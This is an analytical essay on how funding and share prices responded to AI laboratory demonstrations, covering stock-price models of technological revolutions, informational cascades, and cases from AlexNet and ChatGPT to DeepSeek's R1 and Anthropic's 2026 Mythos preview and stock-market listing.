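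Uncertainty raises the new firms' share prices at first, because growth compounds. If a company's profits are certain to grow by 5% a year, they will be 2.7 times as large after twenty years. If they are equally likely to grow by 0% every year or by 10% every year, the average growth rate is the same, but after twenty years profits will be either unchanged or 6.7 times as large, which averages 3.9 times. The second company is riskier, but an investor with many other assets can mostly ignore a risk confined to one small firm, and will pay more for the higher average.

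Good results raise the profits that investors expect, which pushes prices up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the invention, after which a disappointment would make everyone poorer at once. Investors can't avoid that risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return and pay less today for the same expected profits. Early on, the rise in expected profits has the stronger effect on prices. As adoption approaches, the added risk outweighs it and prices fall, even though the technology is succeeding.

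The model's formula for the new firms' share prices shows the reversal. Here σ² measures the uncertainty about the invention's productivity, A rises with the time left to benefit from it, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Uncertainty contributes this much to the logarithm of the price:

if adoption is impossible: ½A²σ²

once the economy has adopted: ½(1 − 2γ)A²σ²

Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, which changes the multiplier on A²σ² from +0.5 to −3.5. As a result, the uncertainty that had raised the share price now lowers it.

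The rise and fall in new firms' stock prices looks like a bubble only in hindsight. In the main version of Pástor and Veronesi's model, an invention has about a 2% chance of adoption. They simulated 50,000 histories and averaged those in which the economy adopted the invention. On average, the new firms' market value rose relative to their book value (the capital invested in them) and then fell for five years. In 5% of these histories, the fall took less than 1.7 years. In the histories without adoption, the ratio of market to book value drifted down. Investors in the early years can't tell which kind of history they are in, and they never expect prices to fall. Historians see the bubble pattern because they study the inventions that succeeded.

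Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with the original code and found that the price fall depends on an artificial assumption in the main version, that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on a single date fixed in advance. Just before that date, one piece of good news can turn adoption from unlikely to nearly certain, so the economy-wide risk arrives all at once. If the economy can adopt at any time, good news brings adoption forward little by little, the risk builds gradually, and prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had also tried flexible timing, but they reported only the ratio of market value to book value, which can fall while share prices rise if the firms' capital grows fast enough.

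Gutierrez and Ready also checked the theory against the dot-com and AI booms. The theory requires share prices to fall while the new firms' profitability is still improving, but in the dot-com crash both fell together. Between October 2022 and December 2025, the share prices and profitability of AI companies rose together, although surveys suggested that adoption was already well under way. The AI evidence is weaker than the dot-com evidence because the sample came from the holdings of stock-market funds, so it covered listed companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and because nobody can precisely measure the chance of economy-wide adoption.

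This criticism doesn't affect the first half of the theory, that uncertainty and compounding can justify a high price for a company with small profits. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) uses the theory to predict that, even without a crash, the ratio of AI companies' share prices to their earnings should fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. A similar decline had already begun at Anthropic, whose valuation more than doubled between September 2025 and February 2026 but fell as a multiple of run-rate revenue.

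### How two investors can decide for everyone

Everyone in Pástor and Veronesi's model sees the same evidence, but investors in a private company usually don't. They can see who else has invested, but not what those people found when they examined the company. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how rational people in this position can copy one another. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow those who acted earlier, whatever their own information suggests.

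Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to be good or bad, and investors decide in turn whether to buy shares at a fixed price. Each investigates privately and reaches a conclusion that is right two times out of three. An investor who thinks the odds are exactly even follows their own conclusion.

The first two investors reach favourable conclusions and invest, but the third reaches an unfavourable one. The first two decisions imply odds of 4 to 1 that the laboratory is good, and the third investor's own finding cuts these to 2 to 1. Investing is still the better bet, so the third investor invests anyway. The fourth knows that the third would have invested in any case, learns nothing from that decision, and faces the same choice, so the fourth and everyone after also invest.

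Investors can rush into a bad laboratory this way. The chance that the first two investors are both wrong is 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 4/9. Otherwise their decisions cancel out and the next two start afresh. The rush therefore happens in 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or 20%, of cases. By the same arithmetic, investors end up staying away from a good laboratory 20% of the time, so the model can explain a long wait as well as a rush. A hundred investors who pooled their findings would almost never be wrong.

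Cascades are also fragile, so a small piece of news can stop the rush. After a thousand people have invested, the odds are still only 4 to 1, because only the first two decisions carried any information. If a newspaper then publishes one unfavourable finding, no more reliable than any investor's own, the odds fall to 2 to 1. The next investor with an unfavourable conclusion faces even odds and declines. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of this research, lists fragile mass behaviour among the main results, along with poor use of information and wrong decisions.

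The example depends on the fixed price. Suppose instead that the price can move, and that a share will be worth $100 if the laboratory is good and nothing if it is bad. After two purchases, the price in a well-informed market would be $80. The third investor, who puts the odds that the laboratory is good at 2 to 1, would value the share at about $67 and refuse to buy. Cascades should therefore be more common in private funding rounds, where a lead investor negotiates one price and others decide whether to join, than on a stock exchange, where each trade can move the price.

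### What a hot market pays for

Venture funds make most of their money when a company they have invested in goes public or a larger company buys it. A rising stock market can therefore attract venture money too, as it did after Netscape went public.

Like the new venture funds, some other investors in the internet boom were inexperienced. Only 12% of professional money managers were under 35 in 1997, but Goldfarb and Kirsch note that these managers were more likely than their older colleagues to buy technology shares. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times more likely to trade with borrowed money than customers of Merrill Lynch, a traditional broker.

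Goldfarb, Kirsch and Michael Pfarrer estimated that fifty thousand entrepreneurs founded internet companies between 1998 and 2002. Investors valued some of these companies highly when they had barely begun to sell anything. In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although its revenue for all of 1999 was about what Toys "R" Us took in a day. eToys shut down in March 2001.

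Some economists think that society can benefit from a boom even if investors don't. Inventors capture only part of the value they create, so markets normally spend too little on innovation. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that manias may make up for some of this shortfall, at the expense of the last investors to join. *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of Quinn and Turner's book *Boom and Bust*, gives railways, bicycles and fibre optics as examples of transformative technologies associated with bubbles. It also cites the venture capitalist William Janeway, who argues that several useful technologies would not have been developed without bubbles.

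### Where the explanations disagree

| Explanation | Speed | Who receives money | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors | Fast once an event spreads the story and people can trade the shares | Many companies, if nobody knows who will profit | When results contradict the story |
| Learning about productivity | Share prices respond to each piece of news; no prediction about funding rounds | All companies using the technology gain value together | Over about five years in the original model; no price fall with flexible timing |
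| Informational cascade | Slow until a few investors commit, then sudden | Whichever company won the first backers | Sudden, after minor public news |
| Hot venture markets | Follows public share prices | More startups, as new funds enter | When listings become difficult |

Prices fall for opposite reasons in the first two explanations. Goldfarb and Kirsch expect a crash when the story fails, as it did for many online shops after a poor 1999 Christmas season. In Pástor and Veronesi's original model, prices fall because the technology is about to succeed everywhere. Profits during a crash can help distinguish the two, and the dot-com evidence favours Goldfarb and Kirsch. A cascade would explain the crash better if prices collapsed after news too minor to change a careful investor's mind.

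These explanations also differ on how concentrated investment will be. A cascade directs money to one company, while hot venture markets and uncertainty about who will profit spread it across many. Both could happen in the same boom, with a few large laboratories attracting most of the big investors while venture funds back hundreds of small AI companies.

### AI laboratories before and after their shares traded

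AI had both uncertainty and a good story well before any leading American laboratory listed on a stock exchange. As with radio, it was unclear whether the profits would go to the laboratories, the chip makers, the cloud companies or the businesses using the models. The story was easy to understand because anyone could try a chatbot.

The missing factor was a pure-play laboratory whose shares the public could buy. Google's laboratory was part of a much larger company, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Before Anthropic listed, The Information's *AI Could Be a Money Pit for Individual Investors* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic would be rare pure-play AI stocks. In mid-2026, econjared's *Updating our AI bubble call* made a similar point about xAI, which reached the stock market that June as part of SpaceX, mainly a rocket and satellite company.

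Anthropic and OpenAI were both still private when they closed their very large rounds in early 2026, so the lack of a stock market listing did not keep money from them. As with Brush in Cleveland, but on a vastly larger scale, well-connected investors supplied the money while the public mostly watched or bought shares in suppliers such as Nvidia. The four factors seem to explain speculation in shares better than they explain how quickly a laboratory gets funded.

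Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave investors the pure play they had lacked and made it easier for novices to take part. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Some of them will know the industry well, so this figure is only a rough measure of novice participation. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reported that more people may come to own the shares through index funds and workplace pensions. Those funds buy by a fixed rule, so their purchases are weak evidence of whether savers believe the story.

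All four factors were now in place, but Anthropic's first day of trading was calmer than Netscape's. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), while Netscape's had more than doubled. American share indexes were at seven-month lows, and a first-day rise also depends on how cautiously the banks set the price. Listing can also work against a boom, because public companies must report their results every quarter, and those reports reduce the uncertainty that speculation depends on.

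If Goldfarb and Kirsch are right, more AI companies should now go public, as internet companies did after Netscape. Few of them are likely to be frontier laboratories, because a new laboratory needs billions of dollars' worth of compute before it has anything to show, whereas an aviation promoter in 1928 could start a company with a few aircraft. A stock market boom would therefore probably spread money mostly among suppliers and companies that build products on other firms' models.

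## Funding of AI laboratories after demonstrations, 2012 to 2025

Between 2012 and 2025, AI laboratories raised most of their money privately, from technology companies and venture funds that gave few details. For most deals, the only public dates are when reporters heard about the talks and when the companies confirmed the result. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI is better documented because a lawsuit by the OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk put many of the two companies' emails and messages into court files. These show that the deal was under way well before the public saw the chatbot ChatGPT, although at the time the investment looked like a quick response to it.

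### A three-person company and a laboratory without a product

On 30 September 2012 a program now called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. Its five best guesses did not include the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had built it at the University of Toronto with their professor, Geoffrey Hinton. AlexNet was a neural network, a kind of software that learns from examples. Most of the field had considered neural networks a dead end.

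The Chinese search company Baidu soon offered Hinton $12 million. On a lawyer's advice, he formed a company, DNNresearch, with his two students and auctioned it in December from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe (Metz, 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*). Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, a two-year-old London startup, bid by email. According to Coinlive, bidding started at $12 million and each new bid had to add at least $1 million. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and sold to Google. The purchase became public in March 2013.

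The auction of DNNresearch came just over two months after AlexNet won the contest. This is the clearest case in the period of investment following a demonstration, because the company did not exist before the win and nobody could have been negotiating to buy it. Still, the bidders were paying for more than one contest result. Hinton's methods had also improved speech recognition, and the computer scientist Ed Lazowska, quoted by the University of Washington (2013), credited them with making possible Microsoft's live English-to-Chinese translation of speech in late 2012. The price rose from $12 million to $44 million because there were four bidders instead of one, not because of any new result.

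DeepMind, which lost that auction, published a paper in December 2013 on a system that learned to play seven Atari video games without instructions about any of them. By 27 January 2014, less than six weeks later, Google had confirmed that it was buying the company. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a reported price of $400 million to $500 million. Fortune (2014) noted that DeepMind had around 50 employees and no commercial product.

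The Atari paper probably explains little of the timing of DeepMind's sale. ETCentric's *Deep Learning* cites a report that Facebook was in serious talks to buy DeepMind in late 2013, so at least one buyer was interested by about the time the paper came out, and perhaps earlier. Google also seems to have bought DNNresearch and DeepMind for their people, paying about $15 million for each member of DNNresearch and $8 million to $10 million for each DeepMind employee.

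In both cases the purchase price went to the shareholders, much as it did when Edison's backers sold their shares in 1879, and none of it paid for computing power. The researchers did gain a parent company with its own data centres and a large research budget. DeepMind's demonstrations after the purchase had no visible effect on funding records. Even AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which influenced some government budgets, led to no funding round, because Google was already funding DeepMind.

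### ChatGPT and the investment Microsoft was already planning

Microsoft had financed OpenAI twice before ChatGPT. It invested $1 billion in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion, and in March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. The 2021 deal came nine months after OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers. The companies did not disclose the deal until January 2023, so for almost two years GPT-3 seemed to have impressed people without attracting new investment.

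Preparations for Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI began early in 2022. At the trial, Musk's lawyer presented an internal email that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that April as the company prepared to invest $10 billion more. GeekWire reported that Nadella did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Negotiations started that summer. On 20 October, The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks were "advanced", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Documents sent to investors had set a target of closing by the end of 2022, as Fortune (2023) repeated in January.

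OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 41 days after the reports of advanced talks. The chatbot reached 100 million users within two months. On 23 January 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a multi-year investment without stating its size. A person familiar with the discussions put the amount at $10 billion, according to Fortune (2023).

The deal was announced 54 days after ChatGPT's release, but the other dates suggest that ChatGPT did not speed it up, since the announcement came about three weeks later than planned in the investor documents. There is also little sign that ChatGPT made the deal larger, because Microsoft had been preparing to invest $10 billion since the spring.

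ChatGPT may still have saved the deal. In 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that Microsoft wanted to see $100 million of revenue before making its next investment, according to testimony by Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, about notes she made at the time. ChatGPT brought in no subscription revenue that year, because OpenAI began charging for it only on 1 February 2023, about a week after Microsoft announced the investment, according to GeekWire. But if OpenAI was falling short of the target, ChatGPT's tens of millions of users may have reassured Microsoft about future demand. Alternatively, the target may never have been a strict condition, and Altman may mainly have been trying to motivate his staff.

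The surge that ChatGPT caused in Microsoft's commitment therefore depends on how likely the deal was without it. If Microsoft would certainly have signed, the surge was zero. If the chances were even, the expected commitment without ChatGPT was $5 billion, and the surge was the other $5 billion. The court documents don't establish how likely the deal was, but Microsoft had spent nine months preparing and was probably more likely than not to go ahead.

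ChatGPT's effect on OpenAI's valuation is just as hard to measure. A sale of existing shares in 2021 implied a valuation of nearly $20 billion, and reports in January 2023 put it at about $29 billion. It rose about 45% over more than a year, and it isn't clear how much of that increase investors had agreed to before they saw ChatGPT.

### What Microsoft announced and what it paid

Microsoft's investment reached OpenAI slowly. In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman, and outsiders began asking how much influence Microsoft had. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported that Microsoft was paying in instalments and that a significant portion of the funding was cloud computing instead of cash. Ten months after announcing the investment, Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the total.

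Microsoft first disclosed its total commitment to OpenAI, $13 billion across all rounds, in its filing for the quarter to September 2024, as GeekWire noted. It had paid $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026, according to its annual report for that year. Even if the unpaid $1.1 billion belongs entirely to the 2023 deal, OpenAI had received 89% of that deal's $10 billion by then, 43 months after ChatGPT's release.

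Computing power was short from the start. In mid-January 2023, Altman wrote to Nadella that "we are just so out of capacity". Two weeks later ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. At least at first, part of OpenAI's new capacity therefore came from scarce machines taken from Microsoft's own AI teams.

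OpenAI closed its next very large round, $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, in October 2024. Three weeks earlier, it had released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Matching each round to the latest demonstration would give a delay of three weeks, but OpenAI had by then been selling ChatGPT subscriptions for 20 months.

### The money that went to rivals and data centres

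Google invested in Anthropic in late 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics, but did not announce their partnership until 3 February 2023, when the public could not yet use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The timing of the announcement made it look like a response to Microsoft within days. Google moved within a month of ChatGPT's release if it invested in December, but ChatGPT played no part if it invested in October or November. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) cites a Financial Times report that Google would get a stake of roughly 10% for $300 million. The deal also gave Google a cloud contract, so some of the money would return to Google.

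Press reports differed on the laboratory's valuation. A 10% stake for $300 million implies a valuation of $3 billion, while the New York Times suggested about $5 billion. This difference is larger than many of the increases that people attribute to demonstrations.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic is more likely to have been a response to ChatGPT. Amazon committed up to $4 billion in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, and finished paying in March 2024. But by then Claude had been on the market for a year and Anthropic had its own customers.

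Spending by the hyperscalers took longer to rise, at least in the annual totals. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these figures for what the companies spent on buildings and equipment:

| Year | Capital spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
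| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |

The fall in spending in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, is misleading because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic, which hid part of the increase in spending on data centres. Quarterly figures show that growth began about six months after the release. The research group Epoch AI used company filings to add up spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, and found that the total grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025.

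Epoch's totals include finance leases, under which a company takes on equipment without paying for it up front, but not ordinary leases. They also include spending on everything else these companies build, because none of them reports its AI spending separately. ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the change in 2023, but a weaker explanation for each later year, as the companies gained AI revenue and had other models to respond to.

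### DeepSeek: the money left first

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best public American models in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported a month earlier that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

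On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, a one-day record. The Nasdaq 100 index fell 3%, and shares in power companies that supply data centres also fell, according to Insurance Journal. Investors were repricing shares, as they had in the Victorian gas panics. They could not buy shares in DeepSeek, so they sold the companies it seemed to threaten. No money moved to DeepSeek, and Nvidia lost no cash. Nvidia's shares recovered part of the fall the next day, and a year later they were 58% above their level after the crash.

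*Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all planned to raise capital spending sharply in 2025, although the sellers had feared that cheap models would lead these companies to cut their budgets. Microsoft had published its $80 billion plan before R1 came out, and Meta announced $60 billion to $65 billion three days before Nvidia's fall. Alphabet announced $75 billion and Amazon roughly $100 billion in the two weeks after the fall.

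These plans are good evidence that R1 didn't deter the hyperscalers from spending, but they don't show that it made them spend more, since large increases were already on the way. Spending kept growing all year. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $78 billion, 89% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025).

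The largest pledge in China came from Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company that competes with DeepSeek. On 24 February, 35 days after R1's release, it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. Alibaba makes its own AI models and also rents computers to companies that run DeepSeek's, so it had reason to invest whichever models customers used. It is very unlikely to have drawn up a plan of that size in five weeks, though R1 may have made the plan more ambitious.

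DeepSeek took no outside money in 2025. Its billionaire founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the laboratory himself and had refused investors for years, according to Fortune (2026). On 17 April 2026, almost 15 months after R1, The Information (2026) published the first report that DeepSeek was seeking outside investment, at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Five days later the figure was over $20 billion, and Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest. The round closed by mid-June, according to The Information (2026). A luggage maker that had invested indirectly then had to disclose the terms. According to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion).

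The headline sum again overstates the outside money, because Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself and everyone else put in about 30 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only a Chinese state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Investors who accepted these terms were presumably very eager, which suggests that DeepSeek could have raised money much earlier if Liang had wanted it.

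The 17-month delay is therefore better evidence about Liang than about how fast investors react to a demonstration. R1 may also be the wrong starting point, because DeepSeek released a new model in the same month that the fundraising became public, according to Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* (2026). The valuation rose fivefold between April and June. Sacra, citing the database Crunchbase, lists a further $15.9 billion raised in October 2026 at a valuation of $90 billion. If that single report is right, DeepSeek raised more than twice as much in its second round as in its first.

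### Billions for laboratories with nothing to show

Some laboratories raised billions of dollars without a demonstration. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and helped found Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product, and Sutskever promised investors neither a product nor a release date. Murati's company, Thinking Machines, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in July 2025, five months after its launch. It released its first product, a tool for customizing AI models, in October.

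Investors in these companies could judge the founders by their earlier demonstrations, which other people had paid for. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet and OpenAI's language models, and Murati was running OpenAI's technical work when it released ChatGPT. Edison's first backers similarly relied on the phonograph. Anyone who counts only a company's own demonstrations will treat this money as unprompted, although part of it may be a very late response to AlexNet and ChatGPT.

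Reputation does not explain every case. Ben Spector, a doctoral student at Stanford, raised venture capital for a research laboratory called Flapping Airplanes without a conventional pitch or a plan to make money soon. In 2015, investors probably wouldn't have funded an equally talented student who offered them the same thing. By the mid-2020s, earlier successes had made investors willing to fund AI research in general, so a newcomer could benefit from other people's demonstrations.

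### Admired demonstrations that raised little

In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. OpenAI wanted to play the full five-against-five game next, and had already told Microsoft it would need 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips. That month Altman made a formal request to Nadella and predicted "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused. One of them, Jason Zander, thought the publicity would help Microsoft's cloud business but was not willing to "take a complete bath" for it. OpenAI went to Google for the computers.

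Microsoft's doubts went beyond the cost. In January 2018 its head of AI research, Harry Shum, told colleagues that a visit to OpenAI a year earlier had shown no immediate breakthrough. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as an interchangeable source of chips. Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. By then Scott had looked closely at Google's ability to train models and become "very, very worried" about how far behind Microsoft was. Nadella testified that he and Scott had also concluded that OpenAI's language models were more promising than the alternatives. Although OpenAI was famous for its game-playing programs, Microsoft invested for the research it thought it could sell, and partly because it feared a rival.

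A demonstration is neither necessary for a large investment nor enough to secure one. The cases are too few, and too famous, to show how much a demonstration changes the odds, but they suggest that it matters less to a laboratory's closest partners than to other investors. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and did not need ChatGPT to learn what OpenAI could do. Amazon and ordinary shareholders knew much less, and ChatGPT probably changed their minds more. If that is right, a demonstration's largest effect may be on funding outside the laboratory that made it, some months later.

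Each delay below starts on the date of the demonstration. The table leaves out working capacity because few of these deals had a public date for when the new machines began running.

| Demonstration | Who received the money | First price movement or offer | Commitment | Payment | Did the demonstration cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Owners of DNNresearch | Within 2 months | Just over 2 months | Unknown; purchase public after about 6 months | Probably |
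| Atari system, December 2013 | Owners of DeepMind | Possibly before the paper | Under 6 weeks | Unknown | Doubtful: another buyer was in talks by late 2013 |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | OpenAI, from Microsoft | Unknown | 9 months | Unknown | Doubtful: Microsoft already had an option to invest more |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI, from Microsoft | Months before the release | 54 days | A fraction after a year; at least 89% after 43 months | Doubtful: Microsoft was preparing the deal by April 2022 |
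| ChatGPT | Anthropic, from Google | Unknown | A month at most, and possibly before the release | Same as commitment | Doubtful |
| ChatGPT | Anthropic, from Amazon | Unknown | 10 months | Complete after 16 months | Plausible, but Claude was also on sale |
| ChatGPT | Suppliers of hyperscalers' data centres | Unknown | Unknown | Spending rose from about 6 months | Plausible for 2023, weaker later |
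| R1, January 2025 | Nobody; Nvidia's shares fell | 7 days | None | None | Probably |
| R1 | Suppliers of Alibaba's data centres | Unknown | 35 days | Planned over 3 years | Doubtful: such plans take longer to prepare |
| R1 | DeepSeek | Almost 15 months | Almost 17 months | Unknown | Doubtful: Liang had refused money, and a newer model came out in April 2026 |

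## Anthropic's fundraising from the Mythos preview to its stock-market listing, 2026

Anthropic's fundraising in 2026 is easier to date than most of these deals. Reporters heard about offers early, Anthropic updated its revenue figures several times, and its stock-market listing in November forced it to publish many of its contracts. It is harder to tell what caused the investment, because investors learned about Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and its new model at almost the same time.

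### From the preview to a $65 billion round

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, when its run-rate revenue was $14 billion. Claude Code, a tool that writes software, accounted for more than $2.5 billion of that revenue, more than double its level at the start of the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*.

Fortune reported in March that Mythos existed, and Anthropic previewed it to a limited group in early April. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, writes that the model could chain software flaws together into a sophisticated attack, which raised fears for banks and electricity grids. Anthropic said it would not release Mythos more widely until it had developed better safeguards.

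Bloomberg reported on 15 April that Anthropic had received offers at a valuation of about $800 billion, which the company at first resisted. Amazon committed its first $5 billion on 20 April, and Google committed its first $10 billion later that month. By 29 April Anthropic was considering offers at a valuation of more than $900 billion, although discussions were at a very early stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026).

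On 28 May, about seven weeks after the preview, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from earlier commitments. Amazon accounted for $5 billion of these, and the other $10 billion matches Google's commitment in April. The remaining $50 billion was new money, mostly from investment funds.

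Because its valuation had risen, Anthropic raised that $50 billion by selling only about 5% of the company, whereas it had sold almost 8% to raise $30 billion in February. The round also came early. Anthropic's previous three valuations were about six and five months apart, so on that pattern it would have raised money again in July anyway.

### Why Amazon and Google paid a $350 billion price

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) took Amazon's investment at February's $350 billion valuation as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. Google invested at the same valuation.

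But Smalera (2026) reports that Anthropic had also just offered to let employees sell $6 billion of shares at the $350 billion valuation, and that many declined. The sale closed days before Anthropic announced, on 6 April, that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion. Employees don't supply chips or data centres, so the price was not simply a discount for suppliers.

Anthropic probably accepted the old valuation from Amazon and Google because they could supply computing capacity, which most of the funds offering to invest at $800 billion could not. It may instead have settled terms with Amazon and Google before the higher offers arrived. Anthropic was short of computers, and had told Fortune that demand was straining its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. That spring it signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new data-centre capacity with Amazon and another five with Google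 and Broadcom, and it leased capacity from SpaceX.

At May's pre-money valuation of $900 billion, the $15 billion of shares that Amazon and Google had bought at a $350 billion valuation were worth nearly $39 billion, a gain of about $24 billion. By November Anthropic had promised to spend at least $231 billion on the two companies' clouds. If the low share price was part of the payment for that computing power, it added roughly 10% to the bill. Rijo notes that Anthropic redacted several conversion prices from the contracts it published, so outsiders can't be sure that the later instalments will buy shares equally cheaply.

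Amazon had done even better from earlier deals. It held notes, a form of loan, that it could convert into Anthropic shares at about $3.37 each. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that notes with a face value of $6.2 billion were worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price.

### How much of the rise revenue can explain

The table compares each valuation with the run-rate revenue that Anthropic had most recently announced. For the listing, it uses third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

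| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation | Annual revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $30 billion round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| 15 April | Offers, not accepted | $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| 20 April | Amazon's commitment | $350 billion | $30 billion | 12 |
| 29 April | Offers under consideration | $900 billion | $30 billion | 30 |
| 28 May | $65 billion round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
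| 18 November | Listing price | $1.51 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

The highest ratio, on 29 April, is probably too high because the revenue figure was three weeks old and revenue was growing fast. By the end of May the ratio had fallen well below February's because Anthropic's revenue had grown faster than its valuation. At February's ratio of 27 times revenue, the company would have been valued at nearly $1.3 trillion.

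The ratio had already been falling before Mythos, from about 37 in September 2025. Had it kept falling at the same rate, it would have reached about 24 by mid-April, valuing Anthropic at around $730 billion. The offers were about $70 billion higher. That gap is a rough estimate of Mythos's effect, and equals about a sixth of the rise in valuation since February. The same calculation for late May gives a valuation of over $1 trillion, so by this estimate Mythos had no effect on the valuation at that point.

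Measured against the trend in Anthropic's earlier valuations, Mythos could have had a much larger effect. The mid-April valuation was $270 billion above that trend, a gap equal to nearly two-thirds of the rise since February, and the gap was about the same size on 28 May. But the trend doesn't account for the jump in revenue, so this comparison almost certainly overstates Mythos's effect.

Mythos itself can't have produced much of that revenue. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic* reports that run-rate revenue had reached $30 billion by March, before the preview, and that analysts attributed the increase largely to Claude Code. In late May, most customers still could not use Mythos, and Anthropic was promising to release models of its class "in the coming weeks". The preview may have brought in customers for Anthropic's other models, so it could have contributed indirectly to the growth between April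 and May.

Most customers couldn't yet buy Mythos in April 2026, so investors could value Anthropic's existing sales separately from the new model. This makes Mythos a better test of how quickly investment follows a demonstration than ChatGPT, which was both a demonstration and a product that OpenAI soon began to sell. Investors still had reasons to care about both Anthropic's sales and Mythos, because the model might bring in a lot of money later.

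### Share prices before and after the preview

Investors who cannot join a funding round can sometimes buy shares from employees or early backers on the secondary market. At the start of April, before the preview, buyers had $2 billion to spend on Anthropic's shares through one platform, Next Round Capital. Holders of at least $600 million of OpenAI's shares could not find buyers, according to Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*, which cites Bloomberg.

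Demand for Anthropic's shares was therefore strong before outsiders saw Mythos at work. The employees who declined to sell at the $350 billion valuation also seem to have expected a higher one. Mythos could still have influenced both groups, since buyers could have read about the model in March and employees may have known much more. The $2 billion that buyers had ready also doesn't show what price they would have paid.

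By late April, Anthropic's implied valuation on the secondary market had reached about $1 trillion. The Next Web (2026) reported that one prominent growth fund had offered to buy shares at a valuation of $1.05 trillion. OpenAI's shares traded on the marketplace Forge Global at a valuation of about $880 billion, only 3% above that of its March round. In the first quarter, sellers of OpenAI shares had outnumbered buyers five to one.

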